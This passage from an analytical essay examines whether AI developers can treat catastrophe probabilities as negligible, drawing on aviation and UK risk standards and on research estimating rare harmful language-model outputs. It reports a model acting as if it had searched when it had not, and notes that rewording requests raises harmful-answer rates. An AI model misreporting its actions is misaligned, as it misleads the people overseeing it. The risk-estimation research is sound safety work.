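|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | One or more occurrences in the life of each airplane | 10^-5 to 10^-3 | Minor |
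| Remote | Not in the life of each airplane, but perhaps several times across a number of airplanes of the type | 10^-7 to 10^-5 | Major |
| Extremely remote | Not in the life of each airplane, but perhaps a few times in the life of all airplanes of the type | 10^-9 to 10^-7 | Hazardous |
| Extremely improbable | No occurrence in the life of all airplanes of the type | 10^-9 or less | Catastrophic |

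These probabilities are frequencies across a fleet. The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times engineers predict the failure will occur over the life of all airplanes of the type, divided by the total hours those airplanes will fly. The definitions of "remote" and "extremely remote" allow for a few failures somewhere in the fleet, so they are weak-form claims. In the last row, however, the FAA expects no failures.

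Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airplanes of one type and each flies 50,000 hours, for a total of 5 × 10^7 hours. A failure with a rate of 10^-7 per hour would happen about five times. At 10^-9 per hour, the expected number is 0.05, and there is a 95% chance that the failure never happens on any of the airplanes. Because the fleet's total flying time is finite, a low enough rate makes even one failure improbable. One can then treat the fleet's whole life as a single trial and go from saying that the failure is rare to saying that it is not expected at all.

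The aviation standard thus combines the two forms, though 95% is well short of what Bernoulli called moral certainty. The 95% also applies to only one failure condition. If the invented fleet had 100 of them, each exactly at the limit, the expected number of accidents would be five, and the chance of at least one would be over 99%. The FAA cautions that its values are not goals or expectations for the accident rate.

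Aviation does not fully solve the problem of who keeps the budget either. The FAA's objective is that an extremely improbable failure should not occur on any transport airplane to which the standard applies. But the FAA certifies one type at a time, so in practice each manufacturer has to make the case only for its own type. With twenty fleets like the invented one, each with one failure condition at the limit, the expected number of occurrences is one. The FAA relies instead on the service record, and has kept the Concorde values because airplanes designed under them, together with its other requirements, have proved acceptably safe. AI developers have no comparable record for catastrophes.

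One of those other requirements is that no single failure may be catastrophic. Engineers must assume that any one component will fail on any flight, however improbable, and show that the airplane survives. During the 2024 rulemaking, Airbus, Bombardier and the Canadian regulator asked the FAA to leave extremely improbable single failures out of a new section on how system failures affect an airplane's structure. Boeing wanted them included, and the FAA kept them in because it judged that leaving them out would reduce safety. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not base its safety case on a single monitor, even with good evidence that the monitor almost never fails.

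The JAA allowed exceptions in very unusual cases, if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure "simply would not occur". This wording expresses the strong form, but manufacturers could not justify the claim by citing a failure frequency. The JAA warned that even extensive service experience without the failure "can never be enough". Manufacturers had to give engineering reasons that were plain to any expert.

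### Which releases are comparable?

Every frequency is a frequency among some set of trials, called the reference class. Castelnuovo's law requires identical conditions across the trials. Coin tosses come close to this, but successive frontier models do not, because the next model may have new capabilities, more users and untried safeguards. These are the kind of special features that Kolmogorov had in mind. An official could also place one release in several classes, such as all 500 releases, the developer's own 100, or the few models that were the most capable in the world when they came out. The rate of catastrophe might differ between these classes.

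A defender of the weak form can reply that the trials need not be identical. If independent trials have unequal probabilities, the frequency in a long series will still very probably be close to their average. The budget also works for unequal releases, since unequal probabilities can be added just as easily. The claim about the series therefore holds, but the official still can't infer from it how dangerous the release in front of her is.

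Suppose the chance of catastrophe per release doubles every year, while the expected number of catastrophes over ten years remains 0.5. The average chance per release is still 1 in 1,000, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is still about 39%. But a release in the first year has a chance of about 1 in 100,000, and one in the tenth year has a chance of 1 in 200. After five years, the industry has made half its releases but faced only 3% of the total risk. Its record would almost certainly be clean. An official who relied on that record would badly underestimate the danger of the later models.

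The FAA faces the same problem when a manufacturer cites an older system's service history in support of a new one. For failures with major effects, the manufacturer must list the differences between the two systems and explain why the history still applies. If a failure of a complex system could be catastrophic, the manufacturer can rely on similarity instead of a full analysis only after rigorously showing that the two systems are similar in all relevant attributes, including how they are installed. It must also show that the older system meets the standard, which typically requires all of that system's design data. An AI developer could at best do this for its own earlier models, since competitors are unlikely to share the details of theirs.

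When a system is too novel for engineers to check their assumptions against experience, the FAA wants extra conservatism in the analysis or design. The manufacturer may be able to relax it later, as service data come in. Whoever manages the risk budget for AI releases could similarly require a larger margin for a model that differs greatly from its predecessors. The margin would make it less dangerous to rely on an unsuitable reference class, but it wouldn't make the class more suitable.

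### When the first failure ends the series

Another objection is that a rate means little if nobody can go on after the first failure. Airlines keep flying after an accident, so one can compare the number of accidents with the number of flights. But the worst outcome that Clymer and colleagues consider is the total disempowerment of humanity, after which human developers would release no more systems.

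In such a series the frequency of catastrophe can't end up near 1 in 1,000. If all 500 releases go well, it is zero. If the nth release causes the catastrophe, the series stops there with a frequency of 1/n, which is at least 1 in 500. The expected number of catastrophes also falls from 0.5 to 0.39, because there can't be a second one. As long as people are still making releases, their record will contain no catastrophes.

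The natural reply is that the rate then determines how likely the series is to survive. At 1 in 1,000 per release, the series has a 61% chance of surviving all 500 releases. That chance falls to 50% after 693 releases, or about 14 years at 50 releases a year. At 2 × 10^-5 per release, the chance would take almost 700 years to fall to 50%.

This gives the rate a clear meaning again, but no longer as a frequency. There is only one history of AI releases, and 61% is the probability that it goes well. The defender of the weak form now has to judge a single case, which the weak form was supposed to avoid. She can call a 39% chance of ruin unacceptable, which is a judgement about how much risk to accept and depends on how bad the loss would be. Or she can require the probability of ruin to be so low that she may treat ruin as excluded, which applies the strong form to the whole series.

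The objection is weaker for less extreme catastrophes, because one that killed thousands of people would not make further releases impossible. Governments might still forbid them, and there would then be too few releases to check whether the original rate was correct.

### What one catastrophe would show

Suppose that the industry does carry on and that one of the 500 releases causes a catastrophe. A developer that had excluded the catastrophe must give up its estimate, but one that had claimed only rarity need not. With 0.5 catastrophes expected, one is an unremarkable result. If all the estimates are correct and the releases are independent, the probabilities are as follows:

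| Catastrophes in 500 releases | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least 1 | 39% |
| At least 2 | 9% |
| At least 3 | 1.4% |
| At least 4 | 0.17% |
| At least 5 | 0.017% |

By Bernoulli's standard of 999 in 1,000, the estimates would become untenable only after the fifth catastrophe. Even then, rejecting them means applying the strong form to this one series.

Measuring the rate directly would take more than 1,900 years at 50 releases a year, because it takes about 96,000 releases to have a 95% chance that the observed frequency is within a fifth of the true rate of 1 in 1,000. A developer that claims only that failures are rare is therefore making a claim that events can hardly contradict. This protects the developer from embarrassment but makes it hard for an official to hold the developer to its word.

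A single catastrophe can still be evidence about the rate, and which rate it favors depends on when it happens. Suppose the true chance per release is either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. A first catastrophe on the 20th release would be about eight times as probable at the higher rate. On the 400th release, it would be almost four times as probable at the lower rate, because at 1 in 100 a catastrophe would very likely have happened sooner. Neither result would prove which rate is correct, but an early catastrophe should make an official much more suspicious of the remaining estimates.

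Investigators would also learn how the catastrophe happened, not just add it to a count. If they found that users had easily disabled a safeguard that the safety case called reliable, they could reject that safety case without waiting for four more catastrophes. Similarly, the FAA does not accept a calculated rate of 10^-9, its own figure, as showing that a failure is extremely improbable if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

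## The view that small probabilities must be weighed by their stakes

Neither form of Cournot's principle takes account of how many people a catastrophe would kill. On a third view, that number matters as much as the probability, so the developer should multiply the probability by the size of the loss and count the result against the release. It should never round a small probability to zero, and showing that the failure is rare is not enough.

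### Is Cournot's principle a fallacy?

In *Ten Great Ideas about Chance* (2018), the statistician Persi Diaconis and the philosopher Brian Skyrms call Cournot's principle "a remarkably persistent fallacy". They know that Borel, Lévy and Kolmogorov believed it, but wonder whether these mathematicians were partly trying to dismiss the philosophical problem of what a probability means. In *Modernizing Cournot's Principle* (2024), Shafer quotes their criticism and adds that many mathematicians and philosophers, perhaps most, now think the lottery paradox refutes the principle.

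Shafer defends Cournot's principle by giving up the claim to certainty. He treats every probability as a forecast, and a few very high probabilities also as predictions. A prediction must be simple and made in advance, and nobody can make five billion of them, so he doesn't have to predict that each lottery ticket will lose. On this defence, the principle concerns what a probability implies about the world and how observations can discredit it. None of the five principles that Shafer proposes for data analysis is a rule for making choices.

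*A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) also does not take into account how much harm an event would do. It applies Cournot's principle to improbable events that are specified in advance, or that stand out because they are very simple or would be probable under a rival hypothesis.

The defence succeeds, but it supports the developer's case less than the strong form seemed to. Someone who is practically certain of an event acts as if it were sure, and Shafer's version doesn't include acting that way. A driver can predict that she will arrive safely and still fasten her seat belt, and an official can predict that a release will go well and still refuse it because of what would happen if she were wrong.

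The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti wanted to abandon predictions because he thought they turned uncertainty into false certainty. He kept only forecasts, his word for expected values. A developer who followed him would report a probability and an expected loss without predicting what will happen.

### Expected loss

An expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's loss multiplied by its probability. A 10^-6 chance of 1,000 deaths gives 0.001 expected deaths, while a 10^-6 chance of a billion deaths gives 1,000. The second expected loss is a million times larger, but any single probability threshold for excluding risks would exclude either both or neither. To bring the second risk down to 0.001 expected deaths, the developer would have to reduce its probability to 10^-12.

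Dividing a danger into smaller parts doesn't change its expected loss. Suppose there are a thousand routes to the billion-death catastrophe, each with a probability of 10^-9, and that at most one of them can occur. A developer that applies a threshold of 10^-6 to each route will disregard them all. But each route adds one expected death, so the total is still 1,000, as before.

The usual reason given for minimizing expected loss, even when a release happens only once, is that over many decisions the average loss will very probably be close to the expected loss, so this policy is very probably the best one. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022) points out that this argument needs the further premise that one should adopt whatever policy is overwhelmingly likely to be best. That premise resembles Cournot's principle, because it bases a decision on a very high probability.

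With rare catastrophes, it also takes far too many repetitions for the average outcome to approach the expected value. If each of the 500 releases in the shared example has a 10^-6 chance of killing a billion people, the expected total is 500,000 deaths. But there is a 99.95% chance that nobody dies from this cause, and otherwise the toll is at least a billion, so no likely total is close to the expected one.

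A better argument starts from rules for consistent preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who obeys four such rules can be described as maximizing expected utility, where utility measures how strongly the person prefers each outcome. One rule, transitivity, requires someone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Another, independence, requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, provided the rest of the gamble is identical. This argument applies to a single decision, so it doesn't depend on a long run, and critics have to reject one of the rules.

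### When tiny chances govern every choice

The main objection to weighing every probability is that an absurdly small probability can decide what we do if enough is at stake. In a case called Pascal's Mugging, a stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you 10^18 happy days in return. If you think there is a 10^-15 chance that he is telling the truth, your expected gain is 1,000 happy days, and he can promise more if that isn't enough to persuade you.

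Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, concludes that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that in cases like Pascal's mugging, people who maximize expected utility will very probably end up poor and near death for no good reason. His opponents deny that a policy is bad just because it will probably have a bad result. Most people who install a smoke detector will never need it, but they were still right to buy one. The rule that justifies refusing Pascal's mugger would also justify a developer in ignoring a small enough chance of a billion deaths.

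The philosopher Nicholas Smith gave a different argument in 2014, based on the claim that no practical rule can demand infinite precision. A carpenter who must cut a plank one metre long has complied if the error is small enough, and Smith thinks decisions allow a similar tolerance. He concludes that for any decision, there is some probability below which a person can rationally ignore an outcome.

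Yoaav Isaacs replied in *Probabilities cannot be rationally neglected* (2016) that Smith's proposal would permit enormous risks for tiny rewards, unless Smith gave up the rule that one should prefer an option that is better whatever happens. A 50% chance of disaster can be divided into many specific disasters, each at a particular second and in a particular way. Each of these can be less probable than any given threshold, so ignoring each one could mean ignoring the whole risk. The two sides therefore disagree about whether small tolerances for individual outcomes remain small when added up.

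*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) raises the same difficulty about how to divide outcomes and suggests a repair. One can rank outcomes from worst to best and ignore the extremes at both ends, except to break ties, rather than ignore each improbable outcome separately. All disasters of at least a given severity then count together, so describing them in more detail doesn't change whether they are ignored. But the rule can still be insensitive to stakes. If the threshold is 1 in 1,000 and the total chance of any catastrophe is 1 in 2,000, it makes almost no difference whether the catastrophe would kill a thousand people or a billion.

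In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) present a dilemma for those who would ignore "de minimis" risks, meaning risks below some threshold of probability. If we apply the threshold to each risk separately, we may ignore many small risks that together make somebody's death certain. If we apply it to the total, we have to know about all the risks, which takes more information and computing power than ordinary people have. The risk researchers Terje Aven and Seif defended the principle as useful in practice, and Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) responded in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* Their dispute is partly about what the principle is for. A regulator with a small staff has to leave some risks unexamined, but the need to save effort is no reason to think that those risks don't matter.

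Kosonen considers a "money pump", a series of trades that each look attractive but together guarantee a loss. The following example uses the shared developer and an exclusion threshold of 1 in 1,000:

1. The developer has booked an emergency team for its release. Without the team, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1 in 600. A regulator will approve or forbid the release with equal probability.
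2. Before the regulator decides, the overall chance of a catastrophe without the team is only 1 in 1,200. This is below the threshold, so the developer ignores it and pays a small fee to cancel the booking.
3. The regulator approves the release, and the chance rises to 1 in 600. The developer can no longer ignore it and pays a second fee to book the team again.

The developer has paid twice to end up where it began. If the regulator had forbidden the release, the developer would have lost the first fee, which it could have avoided by waiting. (This assumes the team charges nothing if there is no release.) The developer's preferences violate independence, because a coin toss that has nothing to do with the team's usefulness reverses the developer's opinion of the team.

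A defender of thresholds can deny that the developer must make the last trade, since it could choose a plan at the start and stick to it. But then the developer would release the model without an emergency team despite knowing that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 600, well above its own threshold. For a safety case, that is worse than losing the second fee.

Weighing every probability by its stakes also leads to problems. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with one year to live. The devil offers to exchange that year for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then to exchange that for a slightly smaller chance of a hundred. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1%. Someone who weighs every probability could keep accepting, but after 50,000 trades her chance of getting anything would be below 1 in 10^21. Someone who ignores probabilities below 1 in 1,000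 would stop after 6,904 trades, because the next would take her below that threshold. She would have to refuse it no matter how many more years the devil offered, although it would lower her chance by the same 0.1% as the trade she had just accepted.

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory must do one of three things:

- stake a sure good on an arbitrarily tiny chance of a vast one
- sometimes refuse any improvement, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk
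- give up transitivity

The same problem arises with losses. Someone who always lets a larger loss make up for a slightly smaller probability must eventually prefer a certain catastrophe to a tiny chance of a sufficiently worse one. Beckstead and Thomas find all three choices hard to accept, but they don't favor giving up transitivity.

Limiting how good or bad an outcome can be is one way to keep tiny chances from dominating decisions. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that standard versions of expected utility theory typically require such a limit, though a very high limit can still lead to strange choices. If an official counts only people alive today, the worst outcome is about 8 billion deaths. A 10^-13 chance of it adds less than 0.001 expected deaths, so she could ignore it without excluding it on principle. But if she also counts everyone who might live in the future,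 the limit may be so high that a 10^-13 chance matters a great deal.

None of these objections gives a developer much reason to ignore a probability of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in a million. The mugger's promise is absurd because its probability is extremely small, and the developer's estimate is not that small. The argument in Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* doesn't help either. The paper argues that we sometimes have good reason to treat a tiny probability as zero because our evidence can't settle how large it is, but a developer with such evidence can't rule out that the probability is larger than it thought.

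### The British compromise

British safety regulation combines weighing with fixed limits. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, set out the scheme in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The scheme divides risks into three regions according to a person's annual chance of being killed by the activity.

| Region | Annual chance of death for one member of the public | What the operator must do |
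|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances |
| Tolerable | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk as low as reasonably practicable |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing further, beyond keeping the risk low |

For workers the upper limit is 1 in 1,000, while the lower limit is the same.

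The operator weighs risks against costs in the middle region. "Reasonably practicable" comes from a 1949 court case about a miner killed when part of an underground roadway collapsed. The court held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Suppose a factory exposes 10,000 neighbors to an annual risk of 1 in 100,000 each, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. A precaution that halves the risk prevents 0.05 expected deaths a year. If preventing one death is worth £2 million, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits would justify spending up to £100,000 a year on the precaution. If "grossly" means at least three times, the factory must spend up to £300,000 a year.

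The lower limit resembles an exclusion threshold, because risks below it usually need no further work. But the HSE doesn't claim that accidents below the limit will not happen, and the legal duty to take reasonably practicable precautions still applies there. The upper limit also restricts the weighing, since ordinary benefits cannot justify a risk above it.

The scheme is hard to apply to catastrophes because its main limits concern the risk to one person. If a model had a 1 in a million chance per year of killing everybody on Earth, each person's risk would be at the edge of the broadly acceptable region, yet the expected loss would be about 8,000 deaths a year. The HSE recognizes that accidents with many victims need separate treatment. It suggests that a risk of more than 1 in 5,000 per year of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site is intolerable. This limit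 takes severity into account, but it is set for accidents far smaller than one that kills a billion people.

### Severity, benefits and delay

A safety case written for someone who weighs risks would have to say how bad each failure could be as well as how probable it is. Suppose the developer's 0.1% chance of catastrophe covers three kinds of outcome:

| Deaths | Probability in the deployment window | Expected deaths |
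|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 10^-3 | 1 |
| 1 million | 10^-5 | 10 |
| 1 billion | 10^-6 | 1,000 |

The mildest catastrophe accounts for about 99% of the probability but only 0.1% of the expected deaths. A developer that aimed only to reduce the total probability would concentrate on this catastrophe, and could bring the total well below 0.1% while nearly all the expected loss remained. Clymer and colleagues recommend a low acceptance threshold for severe outcomes, and the table also shows why this is a rough way to weigh probabilities by their stakes.

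The official must also consider the benefits of the release and the risks of delay. Suppose another three months of safety work would halve all the probabilities, preventing about 505 expected deaths, but doctors could have used the model to save 200 lives in those months. Delay is the better choice. But if users would meanwhile turn to a rival's more dangerous model, causing 600 further expected deaths, delay would lead to more deaths than it prevented. The developer is likely to know most about the benefits and the danger from rivals, but it also has the strongest interest in exaggerating both. A total of expected deaths also doesn't show whether the people who would bear the risk are the ones who would benefit.

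Vast benefits can distort the calculation just as vast losses can. A developer might claim a 1 in a million chance that an early release leads to a cure that saves a billion lives. That would be 1,000 expected lives saved, which would almost cancel the expected deaths in the table. An official who takes small chances of catastrophe seriously can't dismiss the claim just because its probability is small. She has to ask for equally good evidence on both sides, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that no forecaster of human extinction from AI can supply such evidence. If the true chance of either billion-life outcome were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in a million, her total would be wrong by 9,000 lives.

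## What counts as one deployment and as one failure

Anyone who relies on either form of Cournot's principle must first decide what one trial is and which event counts as a failure. Counting differently can turn a negligible probability into a near certainty, even if the model stays the same. By contrast, an official who weighs a risk by its stakes can add up expected deaths per query, per day or per release and get the same total.

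### Choosing the trial

A developer that counts each query as a trial may exclude a failure with a probability of 10^-10 per query, since Borel's human-scale threshold is ten thousand times higher. But to keep the risk over the whole window at 0.1%, the developer needs a per-query probability of 1.1 × 10^-14.

The table shows what both figures imply for larger units, assuming that failures are independent and that each run of an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) takes 1,000 queries.

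| One trial is | Queries | Chance of failure at 10^-10 per query | Chance of failure at 1.1 × 10^-14 per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A query | 1 | 10^-10 | 1.1 × 10^-14 |
| An agent run | 1,000 | 10^-7 | 1.1 × 10^-11 |
| A release | 9 × 10^10 | 99.99% | 0.1% |
| One developer's 100 releases | 9 × 10^12 | practically 1 | 9.5% |
| The industry's 500 releases | 4.5 × 10^13 | practically 1 | 39% |

Different parties would benefit from different units. A developer with the weaker model could report its risk per query, and a company that sells agents could report it per run. An opponent of all frontier models could insist on counting the whole industry's deployments over ten years, or over a century. Even a developer that has to count per release can shorten the window. If the limit is 0.1% per window, the developer may run a total risk of 0.9% over nine ten-day windows, but only 0.1% over a single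 90-day window.

Experiments on language models show how much the choice of unit matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of five small language models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave only their single most likely answer, each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to every request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. The two models therefore look equally safe if a trial is one answer, but Qwen looks safer if a trial is a user repeating the same request 10,000 times.

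In the same paper, Angell and colleagues make a small error by treating an average as a probability. At a million queries a day and a failure probability of 10^-6 per query, the model produces one harmful answer a day on average. They therefore put the chance of at least one on a given day at about 1, but the exact formula gives 63%.

The best choice of trial is whatever the person in charge is deciding about. The official approves 9 × 10^10 queries at once, so her trial is the release, and it would be a mistake to treat a per-query figure as the answer to her question. A legislature that writes the rules for the next ten years should treat all 500 releases as one trial, and an engineer who must decide tonight whether to switch the model off can reasonably treat the next day as one.

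### Failures that come together

Copies of one model share its defects, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. The formula 1 - (1 - p)^N gives the probability of at least one failure among N copies that each fail independently with probability p, so it can be badly wrong here, even when no single fault determines whether the copies fail.

Suppose failures always come in groups of 1,000, because they happen only when something like a faulty software update reaches many copies at once. With an average failure probability of 10^-12 per query, the expected number of failures in the window is 0.09, whether or not they come in groups. The chance of at least one failure would be 8.6% if failures were independent, but it is only 0.009% when they come in groups of 1,000. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, assuming independence overstates the risk almost a thousandfold.

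But some catastrophes may require many copies to fail together. For example, a power grid might cope with one misbehaving agent but not with 1,000 on the same day. At 10^-10 per query, the model fails about once every ten days on average. If the failures were independent, the probability of 1,000 in one day would be below 10^-3500, which is negligible even on Borel's cosmic scale. If they come in groups of 1,000, the chance of a catastrophe in the window is 0.9%. Here the formula understates the risk enormously, and a developer that relied on it would wrongly exclude the catastrophe.

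Queries also differ in how dangerous they are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behavior. If query i has elicitation probability p_i and the answers are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 - (1 - p_1) × (1 - p_2) × ... × (1 - p_N)

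When all the probabilities are equal, this reduces to the formula for the shared example. When they are unequal but small, putting their average into the simpler formula gives almost the same result. But the average is hard to estimate. Suppose that one query in 100 million has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and all others are harmless. The window then contains about 900 dangerous queries, and the chance of at least one failure is 59%. But a test on a million random queries has a 99% chance of containing no dangerous ones.

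Such differences can arise from wording alone. Angell and colleagues asked another AI model to rephrase each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. They estimated a probability of 5 × 10^-12 that Microsoft's Phi-4 would answer harmfully when asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For a rewording that asked about ways to "belittle" someone, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^-3, 300 million times higher. A developer that tested only the original wording would badly misjudge its users' behavior.

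The danger may also change over time. A flaw in an agent's permissions might cause trouble as soon as the agent gets access to real systems, so that most of the risk falls on the first day. Or the risk may rise as users look for weaknesses. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, an essay from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, warns that users may search for dangerous inputs with more resources than the developer's testers had. The table compares three models that all have a 0.1% risk over the first 90 days.

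| Pattern of risk | First 30 days | First 90 days | Next 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.033% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 90% of it on the first day, the rest spread evenly | 0.093% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Doubles every 30 days | 0.014% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

A developer that knew the risk for the first month and multiplied it by three would get 0.28% in the second row and 0.04% in the third, but the correct figure is 0.1% in both. Extending the deployment by another 90 days would add almost no risk in the second row but would be very dangerous in the third.

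Failure rates change within a deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) measured 20 kinds of misbehavior in conversations with OpenAI's chat models. The rate of a typical kind varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and its successor. This makes a constant p hard to defend, though it doesn't prove that users were searching for weaknesses, since OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during the deployments.

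### Naming the failure in advance

A safety case needs to define the event as carefully as the trial. The strong form avoids the lottery paradox only because it applies to an event singled out before the draw, such as a particular neighbor winning, and not to every ticket at once.

The event may not have to be named beforehand. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* tells a story in which the wife of a state lottery's president wins the main prize with three of more than ten million tickets. Her husband argues that somebody had to win, and that a stranger with three tickets would have been just as unlikely to win. Hardly anyone would believe him, although nobody had named his wife in advance.

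The paper therefore proposes a broader rule, which requires only that the event be specified independently of the outcome. A very simple description, such as "the president's wife wins", can meet this condition even after the draw, because somebody could naturally have written it down beforehand. The paper also gives the real example of a New Jersey county clerk whose draws for the top line on the ballot favored his own party 40 times out of 41. If each draw had been like a fair coin toss, the chance of his party winning at least 40 would have been about 1 in 50 billion.

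After a catastrophe, a developer could use the husband's argument and say that thousands of strange accidents were possible, each extremely unlikely, and that one of them happened. This would be a poor excuse if the model had helped a user make a pathogen, since anyone could have described that event before the release. It would be more convincing if the disaster had required a long chain of coincidences that nobody could describe briefly. The broader rule thus helps investigators decide whether to reject the developer's estimate, but it doesn't help the official, who needs to know before the release which events the developer has excluded.

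### A thousand small hazards

A developer can exclude 1,000 scenarios from a safety case without contradicting itself, because none of them has to happen, whereas one ticket in a lottery has to win. But if each scenario has a probability of 10^-6, a developer who applies Borel's threshold to each one separately overlooks a total risk of about 10^-3. The total is lower if the scenarios overlap heavily, for instance because all of them require the same fault.

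Detail alone can make a scenario's probability negligible. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) quotes an exercise in which American insurers had to estimate their losses from a terrorist attack. A car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive cesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday, with a light wind from the southwest. The probability of this exact attack is practically zero. The exercise is useful because the attack represents many similar ones, and insurers need to know where the bomb goes off to estimate a loss. If they applied an exclusion threshold to each scenario separately, they would exclude every terrorist attack, so the threshold has to apply to a broad event, such as a radioactive bomb in any American city.

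Adding up the scenarios leaves out any that are missing from the list. Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those people have only imagined, and those nobody has imagined. They think much of the danger from frontier AI may come from unimagined catastrophes, which nobody can assign probabilities to individually. Nobody can single out such an event in advance either, so the strong form doesn't justify excluding it.

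Their remedy is to have one team invent detailed scenarios while insurance underwriters independently estimate how likely and how costly each one is. Repeated rounds should make the list more complete by moving events from the unimagined group to the imagined one, but they can't show how much is still missing. A developer can add an entry for "any other route to a catastrophe", which singles out an event, but someone would have to judge its probability without a scenario to analyze.

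OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had a harmless failure that was missing from the list. It began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this "calculator hacking", and nobody was tracking it when the model was released. They report that their automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before then. This is encouraging, but it is a single case and the behavior was fairly common.

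The developer must also decide how bad an outcome has to be to count as a failure. Feakins and colleagues consider a model that pursues a wrongly specified goal, and ask whether this becomes a hazardous event only once the damage reaches billions of dollars. A developer that counts only catastrophes will probably have no failures to learn from. Counting every pursuit of a wrong goal will give it many, but it must then also estimate how often such a pursuit leads to a catastrophe.

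### Forecasting failures that tests rarely show

Random testing reveals little about a failure that happens once in 90 trillion queries, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures they rarely or never see.

One approach is to examine the model's internal workings, which doesn't require finding an input that leads to a catastrophe. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that flags an action as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once. If a separate internal feature causes each of these, and each feature is independently active 1% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe is (1/100)^20, or 10^-40. But if the features always became active together, the chance would be 1 in 100.

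The center is aware of the problem and gives a simple example. A network performs a complicated calculation twice and checks whether the results match, which they always do. A method that models the network one layer at a time can treat the two results as independent coin tosses and put the chance of a match at 50%.

So far, a more established method, importance sampling, has done better. It samples where failures are common and then corrects for the resulting bias. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect its harmful answers, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered model. An answer that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often gets a weight of one thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 10^-4, which would normally take 10 to 20 times as many samples.

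Wu and Hilton (2024) also found, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolating from internal activity, and that both were better than random sampling. They tested only small models. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a newer method for events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, which recombines parts of a model's internal activity. Its estimates can be biased when the parts are not independent. Even 10^-9 is 90,000 times the rate the developer needs.

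Jones and colleagues predict the behavior of a large deployment from a small test. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each of up to 1,000 test queries.
2. Convert it to a score, -log(-log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of how rare such a score is.
4. Extend the line to find the score of the most dangerous query that one should expect among, for example, 90,000.

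The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. In tests on Anthropic's Claude models with requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the most dangerous query was within a factor of ten of the correct value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Jones and colleagues also found that the chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is very dangerous, because many small chances add up.

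They tested the method on deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the test, and they believe reaching billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation. In the shared example, however, the window is 90 million times the size of a 1,000-query test. A line that fits over the first factor of 1,000 may not fit over the remaining factor of 90,000. The experiments also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, and the simulated users did not adapt to the model's answers.

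Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of more common ones. Suppose one prompt in ten produces an answer above a certain length, one in ten of those produces an answer above a greater length, and one in ten of those produces an answer above the length of interest. Then 1 prompt in 1,000 produces an answer that long, and the researchers never have to estimate anything rarer than 1 in 10 directly. Their estimates vary greatly with how they generate their artificial prompts, so they warn against reading the results as failure rates in real use.

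Another paper, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), concentrates its tests on the kinds of input that cause the most failures. For models that fail between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 times, this reduces the error in the estimated failure rate to about 1% of that rate. At "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, the model in the shared example would still fail 10,000 times a day.

Realistic examples of a rare behavior are still hard to produce on demand. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing them, and none of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline. The baseline generates answers until some show the behavior and then trains the model on those, so it doesn't work for a failure that never appears.

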